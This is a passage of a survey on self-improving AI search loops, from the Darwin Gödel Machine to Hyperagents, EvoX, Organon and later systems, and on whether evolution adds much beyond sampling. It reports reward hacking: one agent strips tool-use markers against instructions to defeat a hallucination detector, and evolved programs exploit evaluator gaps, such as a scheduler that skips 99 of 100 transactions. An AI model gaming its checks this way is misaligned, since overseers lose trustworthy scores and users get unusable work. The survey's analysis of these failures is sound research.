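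Much of this progress came from better models. The Qwen model in Liu and colleagues' experiment solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks before any evolution, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did after 80 iterations, though on a different selection of tasks. Zhang and colleagues concede that newer models can work with simpler scaffolds on current benchmarks, but they expect harder jobs to still require external memory, parallel work and separate checking. Liu and colleagues' large gains on Polyglot suggest that searching for scaffolds can still be worthwhile, but the gains depend heavily on the task.

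### What people kept fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine controls less of its own development than its name suggests. Schmidhuber's machine could in principle rewrite everything, including the part that judges rewrites. Zhang and colleagues' agents could change their tools, prompts and working procedure, but not the following:

- the weights of the language models
- the benchmarks and the way of scoring them
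- the rules for admitting agents to the archive and choosing parents

People also wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a later system with fewer fixed parts, identifies this as a limitation outside coding. Zhang and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed because training takes so much computation. They also kept the rules for the archive and parent selection fixed, estimating that searching over these too might take exponentially more computation to reach the same results. The rules are code, so an agent could in principle edit them.

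Within these limits, the system tested edits without a person approving each one first, and its agents wrote the code that later agents inherited. But people chose coding ability as the goal, adopted the tests and wrote the formula for selecting parents. This makes it a breeder scenario, even though the agents helped to produce their own mutations.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They state that they did not deploy any of the agents in real software development, so no one had to decide whether to release them. They published the code, and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository includes a warning that it runs untrusted programs written by a model, which could behave destructively. Because the evolved agents were used only in research, they do not add to the share of deployed software that comes from search loops.

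### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate run, the team changed the goal from solving tasks to stopping Claude 3.5 Sonnet from faking tool use. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one case it produced a log of successful tests that had never run. The new evaluator detected such inventions by using special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever the agent used a tool.

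One agent reduced the problem by legitimate means and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored the full 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer find it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, which made such results less frequent, but the agents could still edit the code that contained the markers.

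People set a sensible fitness criterion for this run, but the loop gave its highest score to an agent that did not meet it. This is harder to prevent with a self-modifying agent than in AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's evaluator is separate from the code that the search may change, while the evaluator here relied on records that the agent itself produced. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the changes in the agent's lineage. If they had gone by the score alone, they would have chosen the agent that had disabled the test over the one that had partly fixed the fault.

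## Systems that change their own search procedure or evaluator

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the instructions for diagnosing failures, the formula for choosing parents and the tests, and the system could not change them. Systems published in 2026 let machines change each of these. In nearly all of them, a test that people chose still determines which result is best, but one system replaces some of its evaluators automatically during a run.

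### Editing the editor

Getting better at coding can help an agent edit itself. *Hyperagents*, which Meta published on 24 March 2026, points out that getting better at writing poems doesn't necessarily do so. The Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for diagnosing failures also assume a coding task, so people have to rewrite them for any other field.

A hyperagent combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the job, such as judging a research paper, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. At first, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent's instruction is one sentence telling it to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can read the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds remaining. As before, the loop keeps an archive and favours parents with high scores and few children.

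The team used four kinds of task. For coding, they used Polyglot again. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training. A simulated four-legged robot trains with that formula, and the agent's score depends on how well the robot then performs. During the search, the robot had to walk, but the final test was to get its body as high as possible, which favours jumping. The team kept the fourth task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, for a later experiment.

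In coding, the system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, somewhat below the 30.7% of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had designed for coding. The other results are medians of five runs on tasks kept out of the search:

| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with instructions rewritten by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
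| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did at least as well as the version that people had adapted by hand, although the difference is not statistically significant. Both the archive and the editable meta agent mattered, but the zero scores in paper review exaggerate the contrast between the full system and the two reduced versions. Guessing would be right about half the time, and the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were not in the required format. The reduced versions probably failed for the same reason in most runs, so part of what the full system learned was how to format its answers.

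The mathematics grading experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. The team took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The median result rose from 0.0 to 0.630, while the original meta agent stayed at 0.0. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which makes the edits.

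This is good evidence that a search loop can improve its own method of improvement, but the benefit may mostly be a head start. When the team let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. Here too, the starting agent scored zero because of its answer format.

The evolved meta agents had added features that a programmer might add, including logs of scores across generations and notes on what had worked. One agent detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time, and a corrected version was right 63% of the time. But the agents could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

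### Choosing the parents

In a smaller experiment, *Hyperagents* also let each new agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as random choice. The average test score across the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the evolved rule and 0.532 with the human-written rule. These differences are within the variation between runs. In every run, the agents arrived at versions of a textbook method, the upper confidence bound, which gives a bonus to options the search has seldom tried.

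*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mainly evolves its search strategy, alongside the programs themselves. A strategy decides which earlier program to change, which others to show the language model as inspiration, and whether to ask for a small refinement, ask for a redesign or leave the type of change open. The system uses one strategy for a tenth of the run, then checks how much the best score has risen. If it has risen too little, GPT-5 writes a new strategy based on the record of earlier ones and a statistical description of the current programs. The programs found so far stay in the archive.

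EvoX rates each strategy with a formula:

strategy score = (best score at end − best score at start) × log(1 + best score at start) / √W

W is the number of programs tested in that period. The logarithm gives more weight to progress from a high starting point, where improvement is usually harder. With ten programs, a strategy scores about 0.006 for a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and about 0.015 for a rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

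In one run, EvoX evolved a program for removing noise from a changing signal. The program had to follow the signal closely, produce a smooth result, react quickly and avoid false changes of direction. EvoX began by choosing programs to build on at random. After 20 programs, it switched to refining the single best one, which did not help. After 40, it began to combine programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a faster one, and this produced the largest gain of the run. It later moved to bolder redesigns and finished with small refinements. The final score was 34.1% higher than with random choice throughout.

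Liu and colleagues report that EvoX also beat systems with largely fixed strategies on most of the 196 tasks. People still supplied the evaluator for each task and wrote the formula for rating strategies.

### Letting an agent run the search

EvoX changes its strategy only when a built-in check finds too little progress. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a coding agent in charge of the whole search. The agent decides which earlier programs to read, runs experiments, writes its own tools and submits a program when it chooses. A database records every idea and program with its score and lineage. The agent can apply a rule such as MAP-Elites with one query for each idea's best program, but it can also combine rules or ignore them.

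When the agent stalls, it records what it has learned and ends its session. A new agent starts with the same database but without the earlier conversation, so it is less likely to stick to old ideas. A second agent can read the transcripts and write advice for the next session. In 15 paired continuations of earlier runs, the agent beat the previous best score within two programs 73% of the time with this advice and 33% without it.

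A separate server does the scoring, so the agent can submit programs but has no access to the evaluator. One comparison used a programming exercise published by Anthropic, in which a program must finish in as few processor cycles as possible on a simulated chip. All the systems used the same language model, Claude Opus 5:

| System | What directs the search | Cycles after $25 | Cycles after $100 |
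|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Fixed strategy | 1,248 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Largely fixed strategy | 1,344 | 1,187 |
| EvoX | Strategy rewritten by a model | 1,225 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | Agents that share notes | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | One agent at a time, with a database | 1,016 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than the others did with $100. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests against the original human competitors. CORAL also gives agents control of the search, but it did worse than EvoX here, so agent control alone cannot explain the result. AgentDiscover's agent can also test its ideas before submitting them, whereas the model in a loop such as OpenEvolve only proposes code. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran each comparison once. They have not yet analysed which strategies the agents used, so it is unclear whether the agents found new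 ones or followed familiar rules.

The team also found a loophole in the evaluator for EvoX's signal-processing task. With the loophole fixed, single runs of EvoX and OpenEvolve scored 0.7288 and 0.7286. EvoX's most detailed example is therefore weaker evidence that changing strategies helps than it first appeared.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Huawei, removed the agent's extra opportunity to experiment. The agents that wrote candidate programs could not run them, either in Organon or in the systems it was compared with, and each system had 100 attempts per task. Organon's main agent runs a batch of attempts, studies the results and may then rewrite almost any part of the search, including the rules for choosing parents and discarding programs, the instructions for other agents, the diagnostic tools, and its own procedure for making these revisions.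 It can also undo a revision without losing the programs found since.

Organon had the best score on all ten programming-contest tasks, averaging 2,479 points, compared with 2,056 for EvoX, 2,008 for ShinkaEvolve and 1,923 for OpenEvolve. Its lead was less consistent on other tasks. It won three of four tasks in speeding up graphics-chip code but only one of three in mathematics, and three of the four computer-systems tasks were ties or very close.

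The revisions' contribution is harder to determine. The agent made a median of 11 revisions per run, and on 14 of the 21 tasks at least 70% of the improvement came after the first one. But the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point even without any revisions. Ahmed and colleagues leave controlled tests, such as switching individual revisions off, to future work.

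Their account of single runs shows both the benefit and the risk of letting the agent write these rules. In one contest task, the agent found that redesign produced large gains only from short programs, which the existing rule was discarding, so it changed the rule to keep the best short program. In another, the agent made an error that a standard fixed rule would have avoided. It wrote its survival rule backwards, so the search kept the five weakest programs. It noticed the error in its records, corrected the rule and revived a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from that program.

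### Substitute evaluators

None of these systems changes its evaluator, but language models have been writing scoring rules since at least Eureka, a 2024 system in which a model wrote reward functions for training simulated robots. Eureka then scored each reward function by a separate measure of how well the trained robot did its task. Similarly, in some newer search loops, machines write a quick evaluator, and a slower one made by people checks the results.

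DuoDiscover is a framework of this kind. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, describe a version for chip design called DuoArchitect. The team, mainly at Google, used it to design prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need and load it early into the cache. A full simulation of one design takes more than a day. AI agents therefore develop the designs together with fast evaluators, called yardsticks, that screen out weak ideas. Promising designs go on to two slower tests based on a public prefetching championship:

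| Test | Source | Time per design | Designs tested in 13 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Written or adapted by agents | 1 second to 34 minutes | About 19,800 |
| Search set | Part of the championship's tasks, with shorter simulations | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Official evaluation | All but one of the championship's tasks | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

A substitute evaluator does not have to give the right score, as long as it puts designs in roughly the right order. Kendall's τ measures this by comparing every possible pair of designs:

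τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that two tests rank the designs identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Before the search, the researchers used eight published prefetchers to compare ways of shortening the simulations. Running each task for less time gave a τ of 0.857, which means that 26 of the 28 pairs of prefetchers stayed in the same order and two were reversed. Running fewer tasks gave only 0.5 and changed which design came first, so the researchers kept all the tasks and shortened each one.

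When an agent submits a design during the search, the software freezes a copy, checks that it obeys the championship's rules and runs it through the slower search set on a clean copy of the simulator. It then runs the agent's yardstick on the same design and records how well the two results agree. A bad yardstick can waste time or reject a good design, but it cannot give a poor design a high score in the later tests. The agents never see the official results, because the software keeps those out of their instructions and files.

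The coordinating agent has some influence over the goal during the search. It receives separate speeds for three kinds of workload and can change how much each one counts, which alters the ranking of all earlier designs. The official evaluation combines the results in a fixed way. It uses an established simulation rather than a physical chip, and includes many tasks that the search never used. By that measure, the best design made the simulated processor 9.2% faster than the baseline, compared with 3.5% for the championship's human-designed winner.

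*Janus* (2026) also evolves both programs and substitute evaluators, adjusting the evaluators to match real measurements. Across five fields, it achieved the same improvement as a similar loop that evolved only the programs, but with 59.1% fewer real evaluations.

### Evaluators that the loop replaces

DuoArchitect and *Janus* can check their substitutes against a better measurement. Other tasks, such as writing a good research paper, have no such measurement. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) therefore evolves AI reviewers along with AI writers. Its name refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

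The search runs in periods. Within each period, one fixed reviewer judges every writer, while new reviewers compete on a separate set of papers whose real acceptance decisions are known. If a challenger does better than the current reviewer on that set, the system replaces the current reviewer at the end of the period and deletes all the old reviewer's scores. In a control run that kept those scores, the ranking hardly changed, and the new reviewer had little influence on the search.

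The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, so that a lucky streak does not win:

cautious accuracy = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers)

The beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given the results so far. A reviewer with nine right answers out of ten has a cautious accuracy estimate of about 64%. A reviewer with 80 out of 100 has an estimate of about 73%, so it would win despite its lower observed accuracy.

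A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by a writer from this system, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a loop that used fixed evaluators and about the same amount of search. One of the four reviewers came from this system, though the other three also preferred its writer. No human reviewers saw the papers, so the result shows that the writer had become better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not necessarily at writing papers.

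The evidence from coding is stronger because tests could check the results. An evolving reviewer supplemented the usual tests during the search, and the best agent solved 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for the loop with fixed evaluators. In writing mathematical proofs, the best evolved system had the highest average grade, but a system designed by people produced more proofs that were completely correct.

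The researchers also changed the reviewers' objective. A reviewer evolved by the fixed-evaluator loop accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They therefore collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted papers from both sources at similar rates. It agreed with 80% of the real conference decisions, fewer than the more lenient reviewer did.

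### Whether the final standard can change by itself

The test for each system is whether its standard for choosing the best result could change during a run without a person changing it.

| System | What decides which result is best | Can it change during a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Scores on tasks that people supplied | No |
| EvoX | Evaluator that people supplied | No |
| AgentDiscover | Evaluator on a separate server | No |
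| Organon | Official evaluator for each task | No |
| DuoArchitect | Championship's official evaluation | No |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, coding | Tests with known answers | No |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, paper writing | Current AI reviewer | Yes, by rules that people wrote |

Even when the final standard is fixed, a machine can strongly influence which programs survive long enough to be judged by it. Organon's agent can rewrite the internal checks and survival rules, and DuoArchitect's agents write the measures that screen most designs. Both systems could steer a search away from programs that people would have liked. But neither can make a program win by lowering the official standard, unless it finds a way to tamper with the evaluator.

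In paper writing, the standard itself changes. The next reviewer may reject a paper that the previous one accepted, and nobody has to approve the replacement. If only real conference decisions determine which reviewer wins, each replacement should bring the standard closer to human judgement. Adding the AI-written papers makes the standard depend less on human judgement, because they count as papers to reject although no person has read them. What later reviewers look for then depends partly on what the loop has produced. People still chose this rule, to correct a bias they had measured.

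The developers want to loosen the link to human judgement further. In *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a fixed set of human judgements also limits how good an evaluator can become. They propose that this set be "demoted from target to guardrail". They insist that it must remain part of the selection to keep the search from going astray, but other objectives would determine what counts as better. People would still set the fitness criterion if they wrote those objectives, as they did for the AI-written papers. They would lose that role if the loop wrote the objectives too, which none of these systems does.

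## What the search loop contributes, and how it exploits faulty evaluators

People still set the final standard in nearly all of these systems, but how much the search loop itself adds is a separate question. A program from an evolutionary search may be good because the language model could already write it, because the system made thousands of attempts and kept the best, or because the search found better values for a few numbers in the program. It may also be good because each version improved on an earlier one. This last process, cumulative selection, allows biological evolution to build complicated things. If cumulative selection contributes little, even a large number of evolved programs would be weak evidence that selection is replacing design.

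### Inside 121 recorded runs

Pelleriti and colleagues published every program, prompt and score from their 121 runs as EvoTrace. It covers six mathematics tasks and ten from programming contests. The runs used four search systems: ShinkaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) and GEPA, in which a model writes down lessons from failures. The runs produced 10,672 different programs in total.

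A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and an edit could belong to several. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a researcher's about three quarters of the time.

| Type of edit | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
| Tuning a number | Slightly change how fast a search "cools down" |
| Local refinement | Add a bonus for positions near the boundary |
| New core algorithm | Replace a scan of many graph sizes with a formula |
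| Added component | Give an existing search one more kind of move |
| Efficiency | Sort only the part of a list that matters |
| Bug fix | Check whether a helper function failed |
| Pruning | Delete the last phase of an optimisation |
| Reorganisation | Move a definition ahead of its first use |
| Outside library | Bring in a package for numerical optimisation |

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of a higher score were 3.58 times as high for edits involving an outside library, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits, and 1.55 times as high for edits introducing a new core algorithm.

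They also reintroduced code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched or nearly matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. In one run, edits changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, twice. The share of reintroduced lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as exact copies, but they explain in an appendix that the figure also counts lines that differ only in a number and trivial changes such as comments.

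To find out how much of the progress was tuning, the team took 36 programs from the middle of runs and froze everything except a few numbers (a median of six). Bayesian optimisation then tried 24 settings of those numbers, which improved 22 of the programs. The team also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 did at least as well. One run had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. Much of what the later rounds achieved in mathematics could therefore have come from a standard tuning method. The earlier rounds may still have mattered, because they produced the programs the team tuned.

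Another test took the prompts that had led to 36 record-setting programs and ran each one ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Much of each record score could thus be reached again from the same prompt, which already contained the parent program and other results of the search.

Some of the gains did not carry over to new tests. Programming contests have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which decide the official result. In 30 cases where the team could compare the two, the private score rose in nine, fell in nine and did not change in the other 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public ones.

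### The same budget without evolution

EvoTrace describes what happens within evolutionary runs, but measuring what evolution adds requires a comparison with something simpler. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares it with two simpler methods. Independent sampling uses a language model to write many programs, each from scratch, and keeps the one with the best score. Sequential conditioned sampling works in rounds, each time giving the model a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. New programs can therefore inherit ideas from old ones, but a higher score does not make a program more likely to have descendants.

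The comparisons covered several fields, each with its own limit on resources:

| Field | Limit | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning contests | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

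These results are stronger evidence against selecting parents by score than against inheritance, since sequential sampling did better than independent sampling in two of the three fields. They are limited because the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and $20 is a small budget. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, both simple methods found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had much more computing time, and its users gave it more expert knowledge.

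The problem formulations and prompts that people wrote often mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality problem from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. When Gideoni and colleagues wrote a better formulation of the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints, such as using circles of different sizes. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them.

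The team also had search methods design scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The methods picked the scaffolds that did best on the 2024 questions, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% on the 2025 questions. Asking the model five or ten times and taking the most common answer was much simpler, lost only about 5%, and beat all of the scaffolds. The searches had tested each scaffold too few times, so they had mostly picked ones that scored well by luck. When the team retested the best fifth of the candidates more thoroughly, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

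Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reached a similar result with a different kind of loop. An AI agent had to form a hypothesis, predict a score, write code, test it and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. It wrote a program for finding recurring patterns in DNA that was more accurate than a standard tool and 11 times as fast. Smith then compared ten versions of the loop with the best of many one-shot attempts by the same model. Seven versions did no better, and the full procedure did worse while costing seven to eight times as much. The best version was a bare loop that gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. This was one researcher's work, mainly on one problem, but it too suggests that elaborate procedures can increase costs without improving results.

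### Why the best method depends on the budget

Most papers compare search methods on one to three runs each. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and a third system, AdaEvolve, on five tasks, with 40 separate starts of 200 steps for each combination. All used the same language model, GPT-5 mini. If Mᵢ(t) is the highest score that start i reaches in its first t steps, the result of using k starts is:

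best of k = max(M₁(t), M₂(t), …, Mₖ(t))

A researcher can use a budget of k × t programs for more starts (larger k) or longer ones (larger t). For each split, the team averaged the best score over every possible choice of k starts from the 40.

Running more starts can change which method ranks higher, because it favours a method that is occasionally excellent over one that is reliably good. In an invented example, method A always scores 10, while method B scores 9 in nine runs out of ten and 12 in the other. With one start, B averages 9.3 and looks worse. With k starts, B's expected best score is 12 − 3 × 0.9ᵏ, which passes 10 at four starts and reaches almost 12 at 40.

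A claim that one search method beats another means little without the budget, because the ranking can depend on the number of starts. In the Heilbronn problem, the aim is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve led with one start, averaging 0.0304 to EvoX's 0.0296, but EvoX led with 40 starts, 0.0352 to 0.0350. The best run length also varied between methods. On PRISM, a task of scheduling work on language-model servers, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four starts of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 starts of 22 steps.

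### The scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions

Another of the five tasks was to put database transactions in an order that lets the whole batch finish as early as possible. The time needed for the batch is called the makespan, and the score was:

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

Each program received three batches of 100 transactions. The evaluator checked that the program's list was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that the list included all 100. In a batch of only four transactions, numbered 1 to 4, the list 3, 1, 4, 2 is a proper schedule, but a list containing only 3 would also pass, and it would finish much sooner.

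With 40 starts, the three systems produced these winners:

| System | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | About 255 of 300 | About 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each batch and left out the other 99. This reduced the makespan to 46 and gave a score of 1,000,000 divided by 47, more than four times any earlier result. The omission in OpenEvolve's winning program was harder to spot, because the program completed two batches and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. The scores ranked the programs in reverse order of usefulness, since only EvoX's program scheduled every transaction.

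The exploit also distorted the average score per start, which AdaEvolve led with 4,766. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 starts used the exploit. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve behind OpenEvolve and EvoX.

### Why more search finds more gaps

If each start has a 5% chance of finding an exploit, as two out of 40 suggests, three starts have a 14% chance of finding it at least once, and 40 starts have an 87% chance. The researcher keeps only the highest score, so one exploit is enough to decide the result. The transactions limit how much a proper scheduler can improve, but they don't limit a program that skips the work.

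Inheritance then spreads the exploit within a run. In a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst-affected start, where the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit and over a third of all candidates had the same score. The selection rule was working as designed when it made the top-scoring programs parents. Independent sampling can also find an exploit, but it does not generate later candidates from the programs that use it.

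Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that had skipped most of the task. On PRISM, the top program in 22 of 120 starts served only about 2% of requests, but a separate check on the success rate kept these programs out of the results. The evaluators for Heilbronn and circle packing checked the finished arrangement, and the researchers found no exploits in those two tasks.

The direct fix for the scheduler is to compare its list with the full batch and reject the list if any transactions are missing. To correct the existing results, Oved and colleagues reran only the programs that would have set a new record for their start, and counted the transactions each one placed. This took about six reruns per start instead of 200. The reruns would have been unnecessary if the search had saved the share of the task each program completed.

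Rerunning a program does not catch every exploit. In Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible, each program returned a route and details of the connections it used. The evaluator calculated the price from those details, so a program could understate its costs, and a rerun gave the same false price. The team found the problem only by comparing the connections with the real network. EvoX's best Cloudcast program had a false price of this kind, so EvoX's lead on that task with 40 starts is doubtful too. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled detector, the evaluator relied on information that the program under test could change.

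A later repair also cannot recover the search lost to the exploit. The team had to drop three starts from the scheduling results because all their leading programs used it. With a sound evaluator, those starts would have used their search budget on real schedules.

### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

With these exploits removed, the same runs allow a fairer comparison between evolution and independent sampling. Researchers usually let both methods generate the same number of programs, but evolutionary prompts are much longer because they include the parent program and part of the archive. In these runs, each evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while each independent one used 4,000 to 6,000. For the same money, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

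The table shows evolution's score advantage when both methods had the same token limit. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | With GPT-5 mini | With a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
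| PRISM | Under 1% | 6 to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and system. AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold advantage in scheduling shrank to 2%, almost entirely because of the audit. The results with Gemini favor evolution much more, so the value of the loop depends on the model as well as the task. Small percentage gains can still matter in circle packing, where the best known results are so close together that even a tiny improvement can be a new record.

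The comparison with GPT-5 mini probably understates what evolution can do, because it had to stop when the independent samples ran out. By then, evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded runs. Evolution's scores were still rising, while those from independent sampling had nearly levelled off.

### When building on earlier versions helps

The clearest evidence for cumulative selection comes from *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), in which a language model improved prompts and short programs after seeing examples of failures. In one version, the model edited the best candidate so far, and in the other, it always edited the original. Both versions had the same limit on how many candidates they could test and kept the best one at the end, so the main difference was inheritance.

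Across seven tasks, editing the best candidate raised accuracy on new examples by an average of 24 percentage points. Better feedback did not make up for starting from the original each time. A model that did this but was given a summary of all its failures reached 78.9%, whereas one that built on the best candidate and was given only four failures per round reached 94.6%. Using a larger model to write the edits did not help either.

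One experiment shows how the gains accumulate. The task was to sort a bank's customer queries into 12 categories, but the original prompt did not name them. The model saw four failures at a time and learned the names from them. When it returned to the original prompt each round, it saw the same four failures and never learned more than four names, so accuracy was 31.7%. When it kept its best prompt, new failures replaced the queries it had learned to sort. The final prompts contained 11.7 names on average, and accuracy was 85.6%. To get this result, the researchers had to tell the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. Without that instruction, accuracy was only 37.2%, even when the model kept its best prompt.

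Yang and Shi acknowledge that most of their tasks favour methods that accumulate rules, because the starting version leaves out information that only feedback can supply. Inheritance added nothing where the model already knew the answer. In a date-format task, for example, the model reached 100% without seeing any failures.

Other comparisons favour building on earlier programs. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a loop that repeatedly generates many edits to the best program so far and keeps any edit that does at least as well. It beat repeated sampling from the original program on two of three mathematical problems when both methods were limited to the same number of programs. With a fairly small open model, it slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's published result for one of the three, Erdős' minimum-overlap problem. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN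 Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) studied programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Evolution kept improving over 64 attempts, while prompting alone gained little after the first few.

Researchers agree less about whether archives and other ways of preserving variety are worth using. Beck and colleagues added several of them to their simple loop on the Erdős problem, and none gave a significant improvement. By contrast, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found in *CODEEVOLVE* that their full system, with separate islands and an archive, did better on average than either a basic evolutionary loop or repeated prompting. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles. But they did not give the methods equal numbers of tokens, and each of their curves comes from three runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly without an archive, but that version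 also lacked selection by score, so the loss of variety may not explain the result.

Together, the experiments suggest that cumulative selection helps most when the model cannot write a good answer in one attempt and the evaluator can reward partial progress. Heilbronn is such a task, according to Oved and colleagues, because edits to a good program keep improving it. When a fresh attempt is already close to the best possible answer, a loop can improve on it only slightly.

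### What this means for counting evolved artifacts

An artifact counts as evolved if a search loop selected its final form. These findings show that evolved artifacts can depend on evolution to very different degrees. Some may need a long series of improvements that no single attempt would have produced, while others may be programs the language model would have written within a few hundred tries. The number of evolved artifacts is therefore an upper limit on the number that depended on cumulative selection.

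Telling the two apart requires a comparison with independent sampling that uses the same amount of compute, and preferably also with a tuned version of an early ancestor. Few developers publish either comparison. Google's account of its data-centre scheduling rule, for instance, includes neither, and the rule is short enough that the best of many separate attempts might have done as well.

If sampling programs from the model would have worked as well as the search loop, most of the credit belongs to the model's training and to the people who formulated the problem, even though a machine wrote the program and a test picked it. That would weaken the claim that selection is overtaking human design more than the claim that people are writing less of the software themselves.

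High scores in research papers are a poor guide to how many useful programs evolution has produced, unless someone has checked that the winners do the intended job. A program that schedules three transactions out of 300 counts as a product of evolution and scored highest on the only measure the loop had, but nobody could use it to run a database. Regular use is a better guide, because users would soon notice a scheduler that leaves out most of its work, although they might not notice one that fails only in rare cases.

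## What share of deployed models and software comes from search loops

No one appears to have published a count of how many deployed programs or AI models came from search loops. Peran and colleagues cite a catalogue of over 180 papers on using language models to discover algorithms, but the only production results in their own review are AlphaEvolve's. As a rough estimate based on company accounts and studies of public model collections, search loops probably produced well under 1% of deployed programs and models. These are most common in low-level code at a few large companies, where one short program can affect a great many machines.

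### One evolved rule among 1,000 programs

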